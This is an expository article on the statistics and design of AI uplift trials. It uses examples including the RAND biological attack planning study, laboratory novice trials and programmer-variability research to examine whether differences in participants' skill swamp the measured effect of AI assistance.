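# Does variation in participants' skill swamp the effect of the AI model in uplift studies?

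## What an uplift study measures, and what "swamped by skill" can mean

An uplift study is an experiment that compares how well people do a task with and without access to an AI system. Researchers have run uplift studies on software development, legal work, customer service, and tasks that stand in for a biological or cyber attack. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people with experience of running such studies. They report that the results increasingly inform decisions about releasing and regulating AI.

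Even without AI, people differ widely in how well they do these tasks. In 2024 the research organisation RAND, after a study in which teams planned attacks, concluded that a team's make-up probably accounted for much more variability than access to a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots. If that is true in general, skill may swamp the AI's effect. Whether it does depends partly on the evidence and partly on what "swamps" means, because the word can refer to at least three separate claims.

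### How a trial works

In the usual design, researchers randomly assign participants to one of two groups, called arms, give both arms the same tasks and score the results. One arm gets the AI system. The control arm works without it, usually with ordinary internet access. Because the assignment is random, skilled people are equally likely to land in either arm. A gap between the average scores therefore comes from the AI or from chance in the assignment, and chance matters less as the groups grow.

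Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a trial of this kind with 153 novices, meaning people with minimal laboratory experience. They gave 76 the internet and 77 the internet plus language models. The participants worked alone on five laboratory tasks, such as keeping a cell culture alive, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had objectives but no protocols. The researchers blocked AI tools in the control arm and let participants read discussion forums but not post questions. Assessors who did not know which arm a participant was in judged whether each task had succeeded.

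The choice of control arm determines what the difference between the arms measures. Paskov and colleagues heard of studies that gave the control group internet search, human experts or other software. One interviewee noted that programmers had autocomplete before they had AI coding assistants, so researchers testing an assistant have to decide which older tools the control group keeps. Biology studies commonly use internet access as the comparison. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) also compared an AI system with internet access alone.

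The average effect is the mean score in the AI arm minus the mean score in the control arm. If the means are 62 and 54, the estimate is 8 points. The estimate can also be zero or negative, which is why Paskov and colleagues call "uplift" a misnomer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for the field, prefers the neutral "treatment effect". It also gives a template for stating results: which people did which task, what AI access they had, what this was compared with, over what period, and how large and how certain the change was. A claim that doesn't fit the template probably goes beyond what the trial tested.

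Uplift studies estimate an average effect because the effect on any one person can't be observed. Someone who did the task with AI can't also have done it without AI at the same moment and equally fresh. *Feature selection in stratification estimators of causal effects* (2022) describes this as a missing-data problem in which each person has two possible scores and researchers see only one. Researchers can still estimate the average difference, assuming that participants actually receive the condition they were randomly assigned and that one person's assignment doesn't change another's score. A control participant who secretly uses a chatbot violates the first assumption, and an AI user who passes tips to a friend in the control group violates the second.

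### A model of one score

It helps to write down what goes into a score. For person *i* on task *j*:

Yᵢⱼ = μ + sᵢ + Aᵢ(τ + δᵢ) − dⱼ + εᵢⱼ

- μ is the overall mean: what the group scores without AI on a task of average difficulty.
- sᵢ is the person's skill, as a distance above or below that mean.
- Aᵢ is 1 for someone in the AI arm and 0 for someone in the control arm.
- τ is the average AI effect.
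- δᵢ is the person's departure from it. Someone with a δ of −5 gains five points less than average.
- dⱼ is how much harder the task is than an average one.
- εᵢⱼ is error, which takes in everything else: a lucky guess, a bad night's sleep, a strict marker.

Suppose the mean score without AI is 50 and AI adds 8 points on average. A participant with a skill of +10 and a departure of −5 from the average AI effect takes a task 4 points harder than usual and has one point of good luck. With AI, the score is 50 + 10 + 8 − 5 − 4 + 1 = 60. Without it, the same person on the same day would have scored 57.

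Medical statisticians use models of much the same form. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* (Araujo, Julious and Senn, 2016) distinguishes two ways in which patients vary. Some have higher blood pressure than others, which is a main effect of the patient and corresponds to sᵢ in the score model. Some also respond better to one drug than to another. This is an interaction, meaning that the size of one factor's effect depends on another factor, and it corresponds to δᵢ. Psychologists use the term "aptitude-treatment interaction" when a treatment's effect depends on a characteristic of the person who receives it.

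Researchers running a two-arm trial can estimate μ from the control arm's mean and τ from the gap between the arms. If everyone attempts the same tasks, they can also estimate each task's difficulty from its average score. Skill is harder to estimate, because a control participant who scores 65 on a single task may be good or lucky, and it takes several tasks, or a test beforehand, to tell which. The departures are harder still, because a score in the AI arm combines skill, departure and luck. Araujo and colleagues studied trials in which each patient switches back and forth between treatments several times, which lets a statistician separate an individual's response from other variation. This repetition is harder to arrange with AI, because people learn from doing a task and cannot unlearn it.

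The departures can be studied indirectly in two ways. One is to compare the spread of scores in the two arms. If AI added exactly 8 points to everybody's score, the spread would stay the same. *Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* applies this logic to drug trials, where extra spread among treated patients may be a sign that they respond differently. But this sign is unreliable. In the score model, the variance (the average squared distance from the mean) of the AI arm exceeds that of the control arm by Var(δ) + 2Cov(s, δ). If weaker people gain more, the covariance is negative and can cancel the first term, so the two arms can have equal spreads even when some people benefit much more than others.

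The other route is to measure a characteristic before the trial starts and estimate the average effect separately for people who have it and people who don't. The characteristic is a moderator if it predicts how large the effect will be. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) takes this route. It randomised people with less and with more education to work with or without an AI assistant, and its main quantity of interest was the difference in the AI's effect between the two education groups. This method gives average effects for groups, but it still does not reveal any single person's δ.

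### Which AI, and which skill

"The effect of the AI model" can mean two things. The access effect is the average difference in performance between people with an AI system and people without one. The between-model effect is the average difference between people with one AI model and people with another. If model A adds 20 points and model B adds 21, the access effect is 20 or 21 points, depending on the model, but the between-model effect is only 1 point.

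Most uplift studies measure the effect of access to AI. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants in the AI arm could switch freely between models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, so the trial measured the effect of access to all of these models together. Whether that is the right thing to test depends on the question. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, observes that access to several models may raise performance because participants can have one check another's work. The result may therefore be of no use to a developer who needs to know about its own model. A study can also make the opposite mistake of testing one model and drawing conclusions about "AI assistance" in general, which *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* lists among the threats to a valid result.

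To estimate a between-model effect, researchers have to randomise people between models. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) uses data in which each participant was randomly assigned one of two language models, and its statistical model has a separate term for each AI's contribution. Such comparisons are expensive because testing another model requires new participants. One expert told Paskov and colleagues that a reviewer may ask why nobody tried another model, but an uplift study can't simply be rerun like a benchmark.

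"Skill" can also mean two things. Domain skill is the ability to do the task without AI, which is sᵢ in the score model. AI-use skill is the ability to get correct, useful help from an AI system and to notice when it is wrong. AI-use skill affects δᵢ, but so do other things, such as how much room the person had to improve.

Riedl and Weidmann model each person as having two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI. The chance of a correct answer depends on the relevant ability minus the difficulty of the question, which may change when AI is available. The difference between a person's two abilities is their "boost", which corresponds to τ + δᵢ. In their model, the ability to work with AI includes deciding what to delegate, writing the prompt and judging the reply. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) similarly treats prior knowledge and the capability to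 interact with generative AI as separate moderators.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that if only participants in the AI arm are trained to use AI, the training may also teach them about the subject and inflate the gap between the arms. Hong and colleagues avoided this by giving all participants four hours of training with language models before assigning them to arms.

### Three claims in one word

Someone who says that skill swamps the AI's effect may mean that the effect is too small to detect against the spread between people, which depends partly on how many people took part in the trial. They may instead mean that skill explains more of the spread in scores than AI does, which can be true in a trial of any size or length. Or they may mean that the effect varies so much from person to person that the average is misleading.

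These claims are independent of one another. The invented scores below show four people in three situations. Each pair of numbers is a person's score without AI and with it. For simplicity, luck doesn't affect scores and all tasks are equally hard. Half of the participants get AI.

| | Few participants | Wide range of skill | Uneven benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 40 → 60 | 20 → 30 | 50 → 50 |
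| Ben | 45 → 65 | 40 → 50 | 50 → 90 |
| Chloe | 55 → 75 | 60 → 70 | 50 → 90 |
| Dev | 60 → 80 | 80 → 90 | 50 → 90 |
| People in the trial | 4 | 400 (100 like each) | 400 (100 like each) |
| Average AI effect | +20 | +10 | +30 |
| Variance from domain skill | 62.5 | 500 | 0 |
| Variance from the average AI effect | 100 | 25 | 225 |
| Variance from uneven gains | 0 | 0 | 150 |

(With half the participants on AI, each arm's mean sits half the average effect away from the overall mean, so the AI's share of the variance is the effect squared, divided by four.)

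A trial with few participants can fail to detect the AI's effect even when that effect is large relative to the variation in skill. Suppose the AI adds 20 points to everyone's score in a trial of four people and accounts for more of the variance than skill does. If Ana and Ben are assigned the AI, the gap between the arms is 5 points, and if Chloe and Dev are, it is 35. Even a gap of 35 would be weak evidence that the AI helps, because there are six ways to pick two people out of four, so a useless AI would go to the two best scorers one time in six. With a hundred people like each of these four, the same AI and the same spread of skill would produce a gap close to 20.

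Where the range of skill is wide, AI accounts for less than 5% of the variance in scores. AI still adds ten points to everyone's score, and this effect is easy to detect because, with 400 people, chance typically moves the gap between the groups by only about two points. Both facts matter to someone making a decision. Ben with AI still scores below Chloe without it, but every one of the 400 would do better with AI than without. AI's share of the variance also depends on whom the researchers recruited. In a trial that took only people like Ben and Chloe, skill would vary far less, so AI's share would be larger.

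In the last column everyone starts at the same level, so domain skill explains none of the variation. The average gain of 30 points is large and easy to see, and it exceeds the variation in gains even if all of that variation counts as AI-use skill. But three people gain 40 points and Ana gains nothing, so the average is misleading if the study was meant to be about Ana.

Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy (2023) make this last point in *Causal quartets* with a series of graphs that all show an average effect of 0.1. In one, everyone gains exactly 0.1. In another, some people gain and others lose. In a third, most people gain nothing and a few gain a lot. The problem is worst when the outcome is success or failure, as it often is in laboratory tasks. Their example is an imaginary drug that raises survival from 30% to 55%. Out of 1,000 patients, perhaps 300 would live either way, 450 would die either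 way, and the drug saves 250. The average would be the same if the drug saved 350 people and killed 100. They argue that an average effect therefore depends on who is included in the average.

Researchers who worry about skill in uplift studies tend to hold one of three views, each based on a different one of these claims. The first is that who takes part matters more than whether they have AI, so the people deserve more attention than the model. The second is that differences in skill are noise, and a good enough design can remove them to isolate the AI's effect. Medicine long treated differences between patients as noise too, but *Threshold‐crossing*, an article on the design of clinical trials, describes how the search for treatments that suit particular patients has made those differences the subject of study. The third view applies that change to AI and treats how a person's skill and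 the AI combine as the finding itself.

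## The view that who takes part matters more than access to AI

On this view, a team's skill determines whether it writes a good plan, with or without a chatbot's help. A trial that reports only the average effect of AI has therefore measured the less important factor. The main evidence from AI research is the RAND study of attack planning.

### Fifteen teams, four scenarios

In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) tested whether the language models of summer 2023 made such an attack easier to plan. They recruited 45 researchers, 27 from RAND and 18 from the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, and divided them into 15 teams of three. Each team played a malicious group, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan. The exercise involved no laboratory work.

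The main comparison had twelve teams. Each was meant to include a strategist, someone with biology experience and someone with language model experience. In each of four scenarios, one team had only the internet, one had the internet and a model identified as LLM A, and one had the internet and LLM B.

Four biology experts and four security experts rated the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). Each expert first rated the plans alone, and the experts then discussed them over two days before giving final ratings. A plan's viability score is the square root of the product of its biological and operational ratings. A plan rated 5 and 1 scores 2.2, less than a plan rated 3 on both, because an attack needs both halves to work.

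| Scenario | Internet only | Internet and LLM A | Internet and LLM B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

The eight teams with AI averaged 3.30, 0.22 points lower than the average for the four teams without it. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this big 64% of the time. Teams with LLM A did slightly better than the internet-only teams and teams with LLM B did somewhat worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. No plan scored high enough to be labelled "satisfactory".

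The other three teams all worked on scenario 3. Two had operational experience but knew little about biology or language models, and one of these got LLM A while the other got LLM B. The third, which also got LLM B, was highly experienced with language models but had no background in biology or operations. Including the standard team, three differently composed teams therefore used LLM B on scenario 3. The team with operational experience scored 1.25, the standard team 3.24 and the language-model specialists 5.24, the highest score in the study. That four-point range is about eighteen times the average difference between teams with and without AI.

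The way the top team worked also supports this view. After reading its chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to careful reading of the academic literature. They found that the team hadn't relied on the model for the central ideas of its plan. They concluded that differences in the researchers' approach, background, skills and focus were probably "a much greater source of variability than access to an LLM".

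A single team can greatly change the result of the main comparison. Removing the best internet-only team changes the average effect of AI from −0.22 to +0.04. Removing the internet-only team in scenario 4, which used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario's premise, changes the effect to −0.40.

### What twelve scores can show

Whether the study shows that AI had little effect depends on how large an effect it could have detected. The published scores are enough to work this out. The variance is 0.34 among the four internet-only teams and 0.99 among the eight teams with AI. The standard error, which is how far chance typically moves the estimated gap from the true one, is therefore:

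√(0.34/4 + 0.99/8) = √(0.085 + 0.124) ≈ 0.46

Dividing −0.22 by this figure gives −0.49, the t-value that Mouton and colleagues report. With so few teams, a gap has to be about 2.25 standard errors, or about 1.0 point, to be statistically significant. This matches their statement that the sample could have detected a change of approximately 1.0.

But that is a low bar for "could have detected". If AI really changed scores by 1.0 point, chance would push the estimate below the threshold about as often as above it, so the study would miss the effect half the time. Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which here requires the true effect to be 0.88 standard errors larger still:

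(2.25 + 0.88) × 0.457 ≈ 1.4 points

An improvement of 1.4 points would take the average internet-only plan from 3.5 to 4.9, or from the edge of "untenable" to the middle of "problematic". The study could easily have missed a smaller improvement. Its 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the scores, runs from about −1.25 to +0.80. Mouton and colleagues note that the small sample may explain the lack of significance, and estimate that detecting a difference of 0.22 would take a sample ten times larger. By the same arithmetic, an 80% chance of detecting it would take a sample about 33 times larger, or nearly 400 teams.

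The standard reply to this view is that a trial too small to detect an effect doesn't show that the effect is small. People can easily lose this distinction when they pass a result on. A forum post shared the study under the title *RAND report finds no effect of current LLMs*, although it did list sensitivity to team composition as a limitation. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024), a review, reports more carefully that the study found no statistically significant uplift, and warns that samples in this field are small. But it gives the sample size as 45. The experts scored team plans, so 45 people produced 15 scores, and the main result uses 12 of them.

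Missing a real effect matters more in safety research than in most fields. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) argues that overlooking a model that pushes a malicious user past a catastrophic threshold is worse than raising a false alarm, and criticizes the literature for relying mostly on underpowered designs.

Mouton and colleagues also read the chat logs and found nothing that gave the AI teams a meaningful advantage over internet users, which supported their conclusion that planning a biological attack was beyond the models of 2023. LLM A refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to the internet. This is better evidence about those models than the p-value, but it applies to models that are now more than three years old, with the safeguards they had then.

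### How strong is the evidence on team composition?

The claim that team composition mattered more than access to AI depends on the three extra teams, and that comparison has several problems. The top team started and finished later than the others. Only four experts scored its plan, and the plan did not go through the formal discussion, after which the other plans' scores fell by more than half a point on average. Subtracting half a point from its score gives about 4.7, below the best standard team but still well above the standard team with the same model and scenario.

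The comparison also has only one team of each type using LLM B, so it can't separate the effect of team type from the effect of the three particular people on each team. Scores varied widely even among standard teams using LLM A, from 2.37 to 5.11, although those teams worked on different scenarios. None of the extra teams worked without AI. Mouton and colleagues acknowledge that the inexperienced teams, which did badly with a model, might have done worse without one.

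It is also unclear which aspect of the teams' composition made the difference. Mouton and colleagues suggest that the inexperienced teams may have been held back by a lack of prior knowledge of biology and language models. But the top team had no biology background either, and they say its knowledge of language models didn't explain its success. The remaining explanations are diligence and good reading, which may differ just as much between two teams with identical CVs. This still supports the idea that people matter, but domain skill may have had little to do with the top team's success.

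The twelve main scores do not settle the matter either, even though AI access accounts for less than 2% of their variance. The scenario accounts for about half. Some of that is chance, since sorting twelve unrelated scores into four groups of three would account for 27% on average, but a good part of the spread may come from some tasks being harder than others. The rest reflects luck and the judges' opinions as well as team composition. The 2% is also uncertain. If AI really added 0.8 points, which is consistent with the data, its share would be about 15%.

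The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by a developer, shows the same problem in a comparison between two models. Ten people attempted a biological threat task with Beam and ten with another model, Kimi. Nine Beam users and eight Kimi users scored zero, so the whole 6.2-point difference between the averages came from three people. The report treats the comparison as inconclusive but says that neither model offers material uplift to novices. Ten people per model are too few to establish that, because if one in ten scores above zero, the true proportion could be anything from under 1% to about 45%.

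### The case for not testing at all

If people vary this much, perhaps small trials shouldn't attempt a statistical test. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded this after running their pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory. They recruited ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology and randomly assigned five to use ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five to use the internet alone. Over three days, participants had to get bacteria to take up a piece of DNA, grow the bacteria and make them produce a harmless protein.

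On the first attempt, three of the five people with AI completed all three days, compared with one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the figures were four with AI and three without. Laboratory analysis confirmed the protein in samples from three people in the AI group and two in the other group.

Chance could explain the first result, 60% against 20%, even though the difference looks large. If four of the ten participants were going to succeed with or without AI, random assignment would put at least three of them in the AI group about one time in four. With groups of five, a standard exact test finds a significant difference only if the groups differ by at least four successes. Staff also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden differences between the groups.

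Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that looking for statistical power, or any formal test of a hypothesis, "does not make sense for uplift studies" because people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer a detailed record of what people did at each stage, including the number and type of mistakes. In preparatory sessions with an earlier version of ChatGPT, for example, they noticed that the model's instructions repeatedly included pressing a red button that the equipment didn't have. A developer can act on an observation like this, which a comparison of success rates wouldn't have revealed.

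This is a good argument for recording more than success or failure, but a less convincing one against testing. In a randomised trial, variation between people raises the number of participants needed but doesn't bias the estimate of the average effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues partly accept this, saying that a larger study is more likely to capture important interactions and that a very diverse group would need a much larger sample. Descriptive studies also need enough participants, because a mistake seen in two people out of five may be common or rare among novices in general.

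Their practical point is stronger. If researchers can't afford a study large enough to test the average effect, they will learn more from observing ten people carefully than from a meaningless p-value. Even a well-funded study can be too small. The trial by Hong and colleagues had 153 participants but was underpowered because fewer of them completed the tasks than expected.

Romero-Severson and colleagues also defend description by arguing that uplift studies don't currently feed into decisions that need a single yes or no. That is no longer always true. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) set criteria in advance for when uplift counts as material, ran a much larger planning study than RAND's, and report that the findings informed deployment decisions.

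### Programmers and the 28-to-1 ratio

The idea that people matter more than their tools long predates language models. In the 1960s, computing centres had to decide whether programmers should work online, at a terminal, or offline, handing in a job and waiting for the result. Sackman, Erikson and Grant (1968), in *Exploratory Experimental Studies Comparing Online and Offline Programming Performance*, had twelve experienced programmers each write two programs and debug one online and the other offline, where results took two hours to come back.

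Programmers debugged faster online than offline, averaging 34.5 hours instead of 50.2 on the harder program and 4.0 instead of 12.3 on the easier one. But on the harder program, the slowest programmer took 170 hours and the fastest took 6, a ratio of 28 to 1. Sackman and colleagues wrote that these individual differences were perhaps their most important practical finding.

Dickey (1981), in *Programmer Variability*, traced the ratio's spread from a 1968 NATO conference to the trade press and several textbooks, and went back to the original data. The programmer who took 170 hours had worked offline in machine language, while the one who took 6 hours had worked online in a higher-level language. The ratio was meant to show that people matter more than tools, but it included the effect of the tools. After allowing for the system, the language and prior experience with the system, Dickey attributed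 a ratio of only about 5 to 1 to the programmers themselves.

In *The 28:1 Grant/Sackman legend is misleading*, Prechelt (1999) made fewer adjustments and got higher figures. Comparing only people who worked under the same conditions gave 14 to 1, and leaving out those who used machine language gave 9.5 to 1. But Prechelt also objected to comparing the best with the worst, because the ratio depends on only two people. It also tends to grow with the size of the group, since a larger group is more likely to include someone slower.

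This distortion grows with the size of the group. Suppose the logarithms of programmers' times follow a bell curve, and a typical member of the slower half takes twice as long as a typical member of the faster half. In a group of 12, the slowest would typically take about 5 times as long as the fastest. The ratio would be about 13 in a group of 100 and about 28 in a group of 1,000, with no change in how much programmers differ. Real data show a similar gap between the two measures. *Empirical Software Engineering Vignettes* (2022) describes a set of Java programmers whose times ranged from 3.8 to 63 hours, a ratio of 17, while the typical slower programmer took 2.55 times as long as the typical faster one.

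Prechelt then collected work times for 614 people from many software experiments that compared methods or tools. The typical slower programmer took about twice as long as the typical faster one. In half of the experiments, the slower method or tool took no more than 14% longer than the faster one, after a correction for chance. Prechelt concluded that, even without the legend, differences between individuals were much larger than the effects of the methods or tools.

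This is the best evidence for the view, because it comes from many experiments and uses a fair measure of spread. One limit on its relevance to AI is that researchers choose what to test. As Prechelt remarks, nobody needs an experiment to compare writing a database query in a suitable language with writing it in assembler, so very large effects are rare in such a collection. The effect of AI assistance could be closer to the assembler case than to the typical 14%.

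The other is that an effect large enough to matter can account for little of the variance, as the earlier example with a wide range of skill showed. With the two-to-one spread in the imagined group, a 14% difference accounts for less than 2% of the variance in the logarithm of work times. Abelson (1985) makes the same point about baseball in *A Variance Explanation Paradox*. Batting skill explains far less of what happens in a single turn at bat than people expect, and he argues that the percentage of variance explained is a misleading guide to a factor's influence.

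An effect of 14% is also easy to miss. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 240 people per group, but the groups in Prechelt's collection averaged 11. Even for experiments with at least 12 people per group, he estimated that the average chance of detecting a difference was less than 40%.

Sackman and colleagues had this problem themselves. The difference in raw debugging hours between online and offline work wasn't statistically significant. It became significant after they transformed the scores to reduce the influence of extreme times and adjusted for skill, which they measured by how long each programmer had taken to write the code. Prechelt wanted simple tests that predict how well a person will do a given kind of task, so that experimenters could match participants and get more sensitive results. Mouton and colleagues also called their method's sensitivity to team composition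 a drawback, and proposed using more teams with more standardised skills.

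## The view that skill variation is noise a good design can remove

Pretests and standardised teams are both ways to reduce the noise from differences in skill. On this view, if skill swamps the AI's effect, the trial needs a better design or a bigger budget. The statistical basis for this is sound, because in a randomised trial differences in skill make the estimate of the AI's effect less precise but don't bias it.

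But researchers normally run a trial only once, and chance can leave the arms of a small trial badly unbalanced in skill. With *n* people per arm, the average skill of the two arms typically differs by √(2/*n*) standard deviations (SDs) of individual skill. That is 0.63 SD with five people per arm, 0.45 with ten and 0.18 with 63. The gap exceeds half an SD about 43% of the time with five people per arm, and about 0.5% of the time with 63.

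### How many people a trial needs

A rule of thumb gives the number of people per arm for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of *d* SDs:

n ≈ 16/d²

The 16 comes from the calculation used for the RAND study, with slightly lower figures because the samples are larger. A gap between two arms is significant at 1.96 standard errors, and the true effect must be another 0.84 larger, or 2.8 in all, for a study to have an 80% chance of a significant result. The standard error of the gap is √(2/*n*) SDs, so *n* is 2 × 2.8²/*d*², or about 15.7/*d*². An effect of 0.5 SD therefore needs about 63 people per arm, and an effect of 0.2 SD needs about 393.

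Variation in skill enters this formula through the SD. If AI adds 8 points and scores have an SD of 16, the effect is 0.5 SD. In a more mixed group with an SD of 40, the same 8 points are only 0.2 SD, and the trial needs about six times as many people. Recruiting people of similar skill is therefore the easiest way to gain precision, but the result applies only to people like them.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 SD when no better benchmark is available. It also recommends requiring a p-value below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, before claiming a new effect of AI. This raises the required sample size by about 70%.

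| True effect | People per arm, p < 0.05 | People per arm, p < 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 SD | 63 | 107 |
| 0.4 SD | 99 | 167 |
| 0.3 SD | 175 | 296 |
| 0.2 SD | 393 | 666 |

The guidelines give the example of a trial with 30 people per arm and a true effect of 0.4 SD. Such a trial would detect the effect about a third of the time at the usual significance threshold and about one time in ten at the stricter one. Only an estimate above 0.5 SD would be significant at the usual threshold, so every significant result in the right direction would overstate the true effect by at least a quarter.

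The argument for the stricter threshold is that a false positive in an early study would set a bad precedent for a young field. That makes sense for a claim that AI raises productivity. The stricter threshold suits safety trials less well, because missing a real effect there could be harmful. A trial with 63 people per arm has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.5 SD at the usual threshold but only a 50% chance at the stricter one.

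### Measuring skill beforehand

A trial needs fewer participants if the researchers measure skill beforehand. They give everyone a pretest before assignment and use a regression to estimate how well it predicts the final score. Suppose the AI arm happens to score 4 points higher on the pretest, on average, and each pretest point predicts 0.7 points on the final task. The AI arm should then finish 2.8 points ahead even if AI has no effect. If it finishes 8 points ahead, the adjusted estimate of the AI's effect is 5.2 points.

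How much a pretest reduces the number of participants needed depends on its correlation with the final score. Adjusting for the pretest multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 minus the squared correlation (Arbour, Ben-Michael and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments*). With a correlation of 0.7, the multiplier is 1 − 0.49 = 0.51, so the trial that needed 63 people per arm would need about 32.

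Adjustment often removes less variance in real trials. Arbour and colleagues cite a review of eight large social science experiments in which adjusting for characteristics measured beforehand cut the variance by a median of about 25%. A comparison of methods across 50 medical trials found median reductions of 13% for outcomes on a continuous scale and 5% for yes-or-no outcomes. In the 0.5 SD example, these reductions would lower the required sample from 63 people per arm to about 47, 55 and 60, respectively. A pretest that closely resembles the final task should do better than general background data, but laboratory studies that record only whether each person succeeded may still benefit little from adjustment.

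Regression is also safer than subtracting each person's pretest score from their final score. A regression uses the data to set the pretest's weight, so a useless pretest gets a weight near zero and the estimate is close to the plain difference between the arms. Subtraction always gives the pretest full weight. If both tests have the same spread, subtraction reduces the variance only when their correlation is above 0.5, and at a correlation of 0.3 it makes the variance 40% larger.

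Arbour and colleagues mainly study a newer source of predictions, AI models. Researchers ask a model to predict each participant's result, then put the prediction into the regression like a pretest score. In an uplift study, the model might base its predictions on participants' CVs or earlier code. Arbour and colleagues tried the method on a large set of survey experiments, an email marketing test and an experiment on a technology platform. They found modest gains in precision, and expect larger ones in studies with a lot of text to draw on. When the data are already in a table, conventional prediction methods can match or beat a language model.

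A prediction used in this way can be far too high or too low for everyone, as long as it rises and falls with the real scores. But if researchers replaced the control group with a model's predictions of what each AI user would have scored without AI, those predictions would have to be right on average. Arbour and colleagues warn that this "digital twin" estimate is otherwise biased, and that language models' predictions are rarely right on average.

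Researchers can also use the pretest earlier, when they assign people to arms. In stratified assignment, they sort participants into groups of similar skill and randomise within each group. In the earlier example with four participants, simple random assignment could produce an estimate from 5 to 35 points. If the researchers pair Ana with Ben and Chloe with Dev, and give AI to one member of each pair, the estimate must fall between 15 and 25.

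In the 0.5 SD example, splitting participants into a stronger and a weaker half on a pretest with a correlation of 0.7 reduces the number needed per arm from 63 to about 43. Finer groups bring it closer to the 32 needed with regression. The guidelines recommend stratifying on both domain expertise and AI literacy, and randomising in small blocks within each stratum if the trial has fewer than 500 people. They also require collecting these data before assignment. If participants take the test after they have started using AI, their answers may already reflect its help, and adjusting for them would remove part of the effect the trial is meant to measure.

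### Comparing people with themselves

In a within-person design, each participant does some tasks with AI and some without. Under the score model, if person *i* does task *j* with AI and task *k* without it, the difference between the two scores is:

τ + δᵢ − (dⱼ − dₖ) + (εᵢⱼ − εᵢₖ)

The person's skill, sᵢ, has disappeared because it was part of both scores.

Each person works under both conditions and so has two scores. If each score has a variance of 1 and the two correlate at 0.7, the difference between them has a variance of 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD then requires 2.8² × 0.6/0.5², or about 19 people in total (about 21 with a correction for the small sample). The simple two-arm trial needs 126.

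The savings depend heavily on the correlation, as these approximate totals for the same 0.5 SD effect show:

| Design | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two arms, subtracting the pretest | 176 | 126 | 75 |
| Two arms, regression on the pretest | 114 | 94 | 64 |
| Within-person | 44 | 31 | 19 |

People's scores on two different tasks may correlate at well below 0.7, and one task may be much harder than the other. Researchers can randomise which task each person does with AI, so that difficulty doesn't favour either condition. They can also work out in advance how hard each task is. *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists standardised task libraries among the emerging solutions, and these could include the difficulty of each task.

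When each participant does many tasks, researchers can fit a statistical model with a separate term for each person's general skill level. The estimated AI effect then comes from comparing each person's tasks with AI to the same person's tasks without it. This removes stable differences in skill, even without a pretest.

More tasks per person can't fully replace more people. If individual gains from AI have an SD of 0.5, a sample of ten people leaves a standard error of at least 0.5/√10, or about 0.16 SD, in the estimate for the wider population. Giving each person another hundred tasks would measure those ten people's gains very precisely, but it wouldn't lower that minimum.

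### Counting teams

When each team gets one score for its work, as in the RAND study, the sample size is the number of teams. Detecting an effect of 0.5 SD in team scores takes about 63 teams per arm. With three members each, that is 189 people per arm, or 378 in all.

If the researchers score each member separately, three members tell them more than one would, but less than three strangers would, because teammates share information and habits. The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance as the share of the variance in scores that lies between teams. For teams of *m* people, the required number of participants grows by a factor called the design effect:

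1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation

With teams of three and an intraclass correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1.4, so each arm needs about 88 people, or 30 teams, instead of 63 people. At a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 2, and each arm needs 126 people, or 42 teams. If teammates always got identical scores, the design effect would be 3, and each arm would need 63 teams, the same number as if each team received a single score.

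Researchers who treat team members as independent will be overconfident in their results. With an intraclass correlation of 0.5, they would find a statistically significant effect of a useless AI about 17% of the time instead of 5%. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends that researchers report the intraclass correlation. This would also help others plan team trials, because without a figure from an earlier study they have to guess whether they need 30 teams per arm or 60.

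### METR's trials of software developers

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, combined several of these methods in a trial of programmers, reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and paid them $150 an hour. The developers listed real bugs and features they wanted to work on and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without, which took two hours each on average. When they could use AI, they mostly worked in a code editor called Cursor Pro with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

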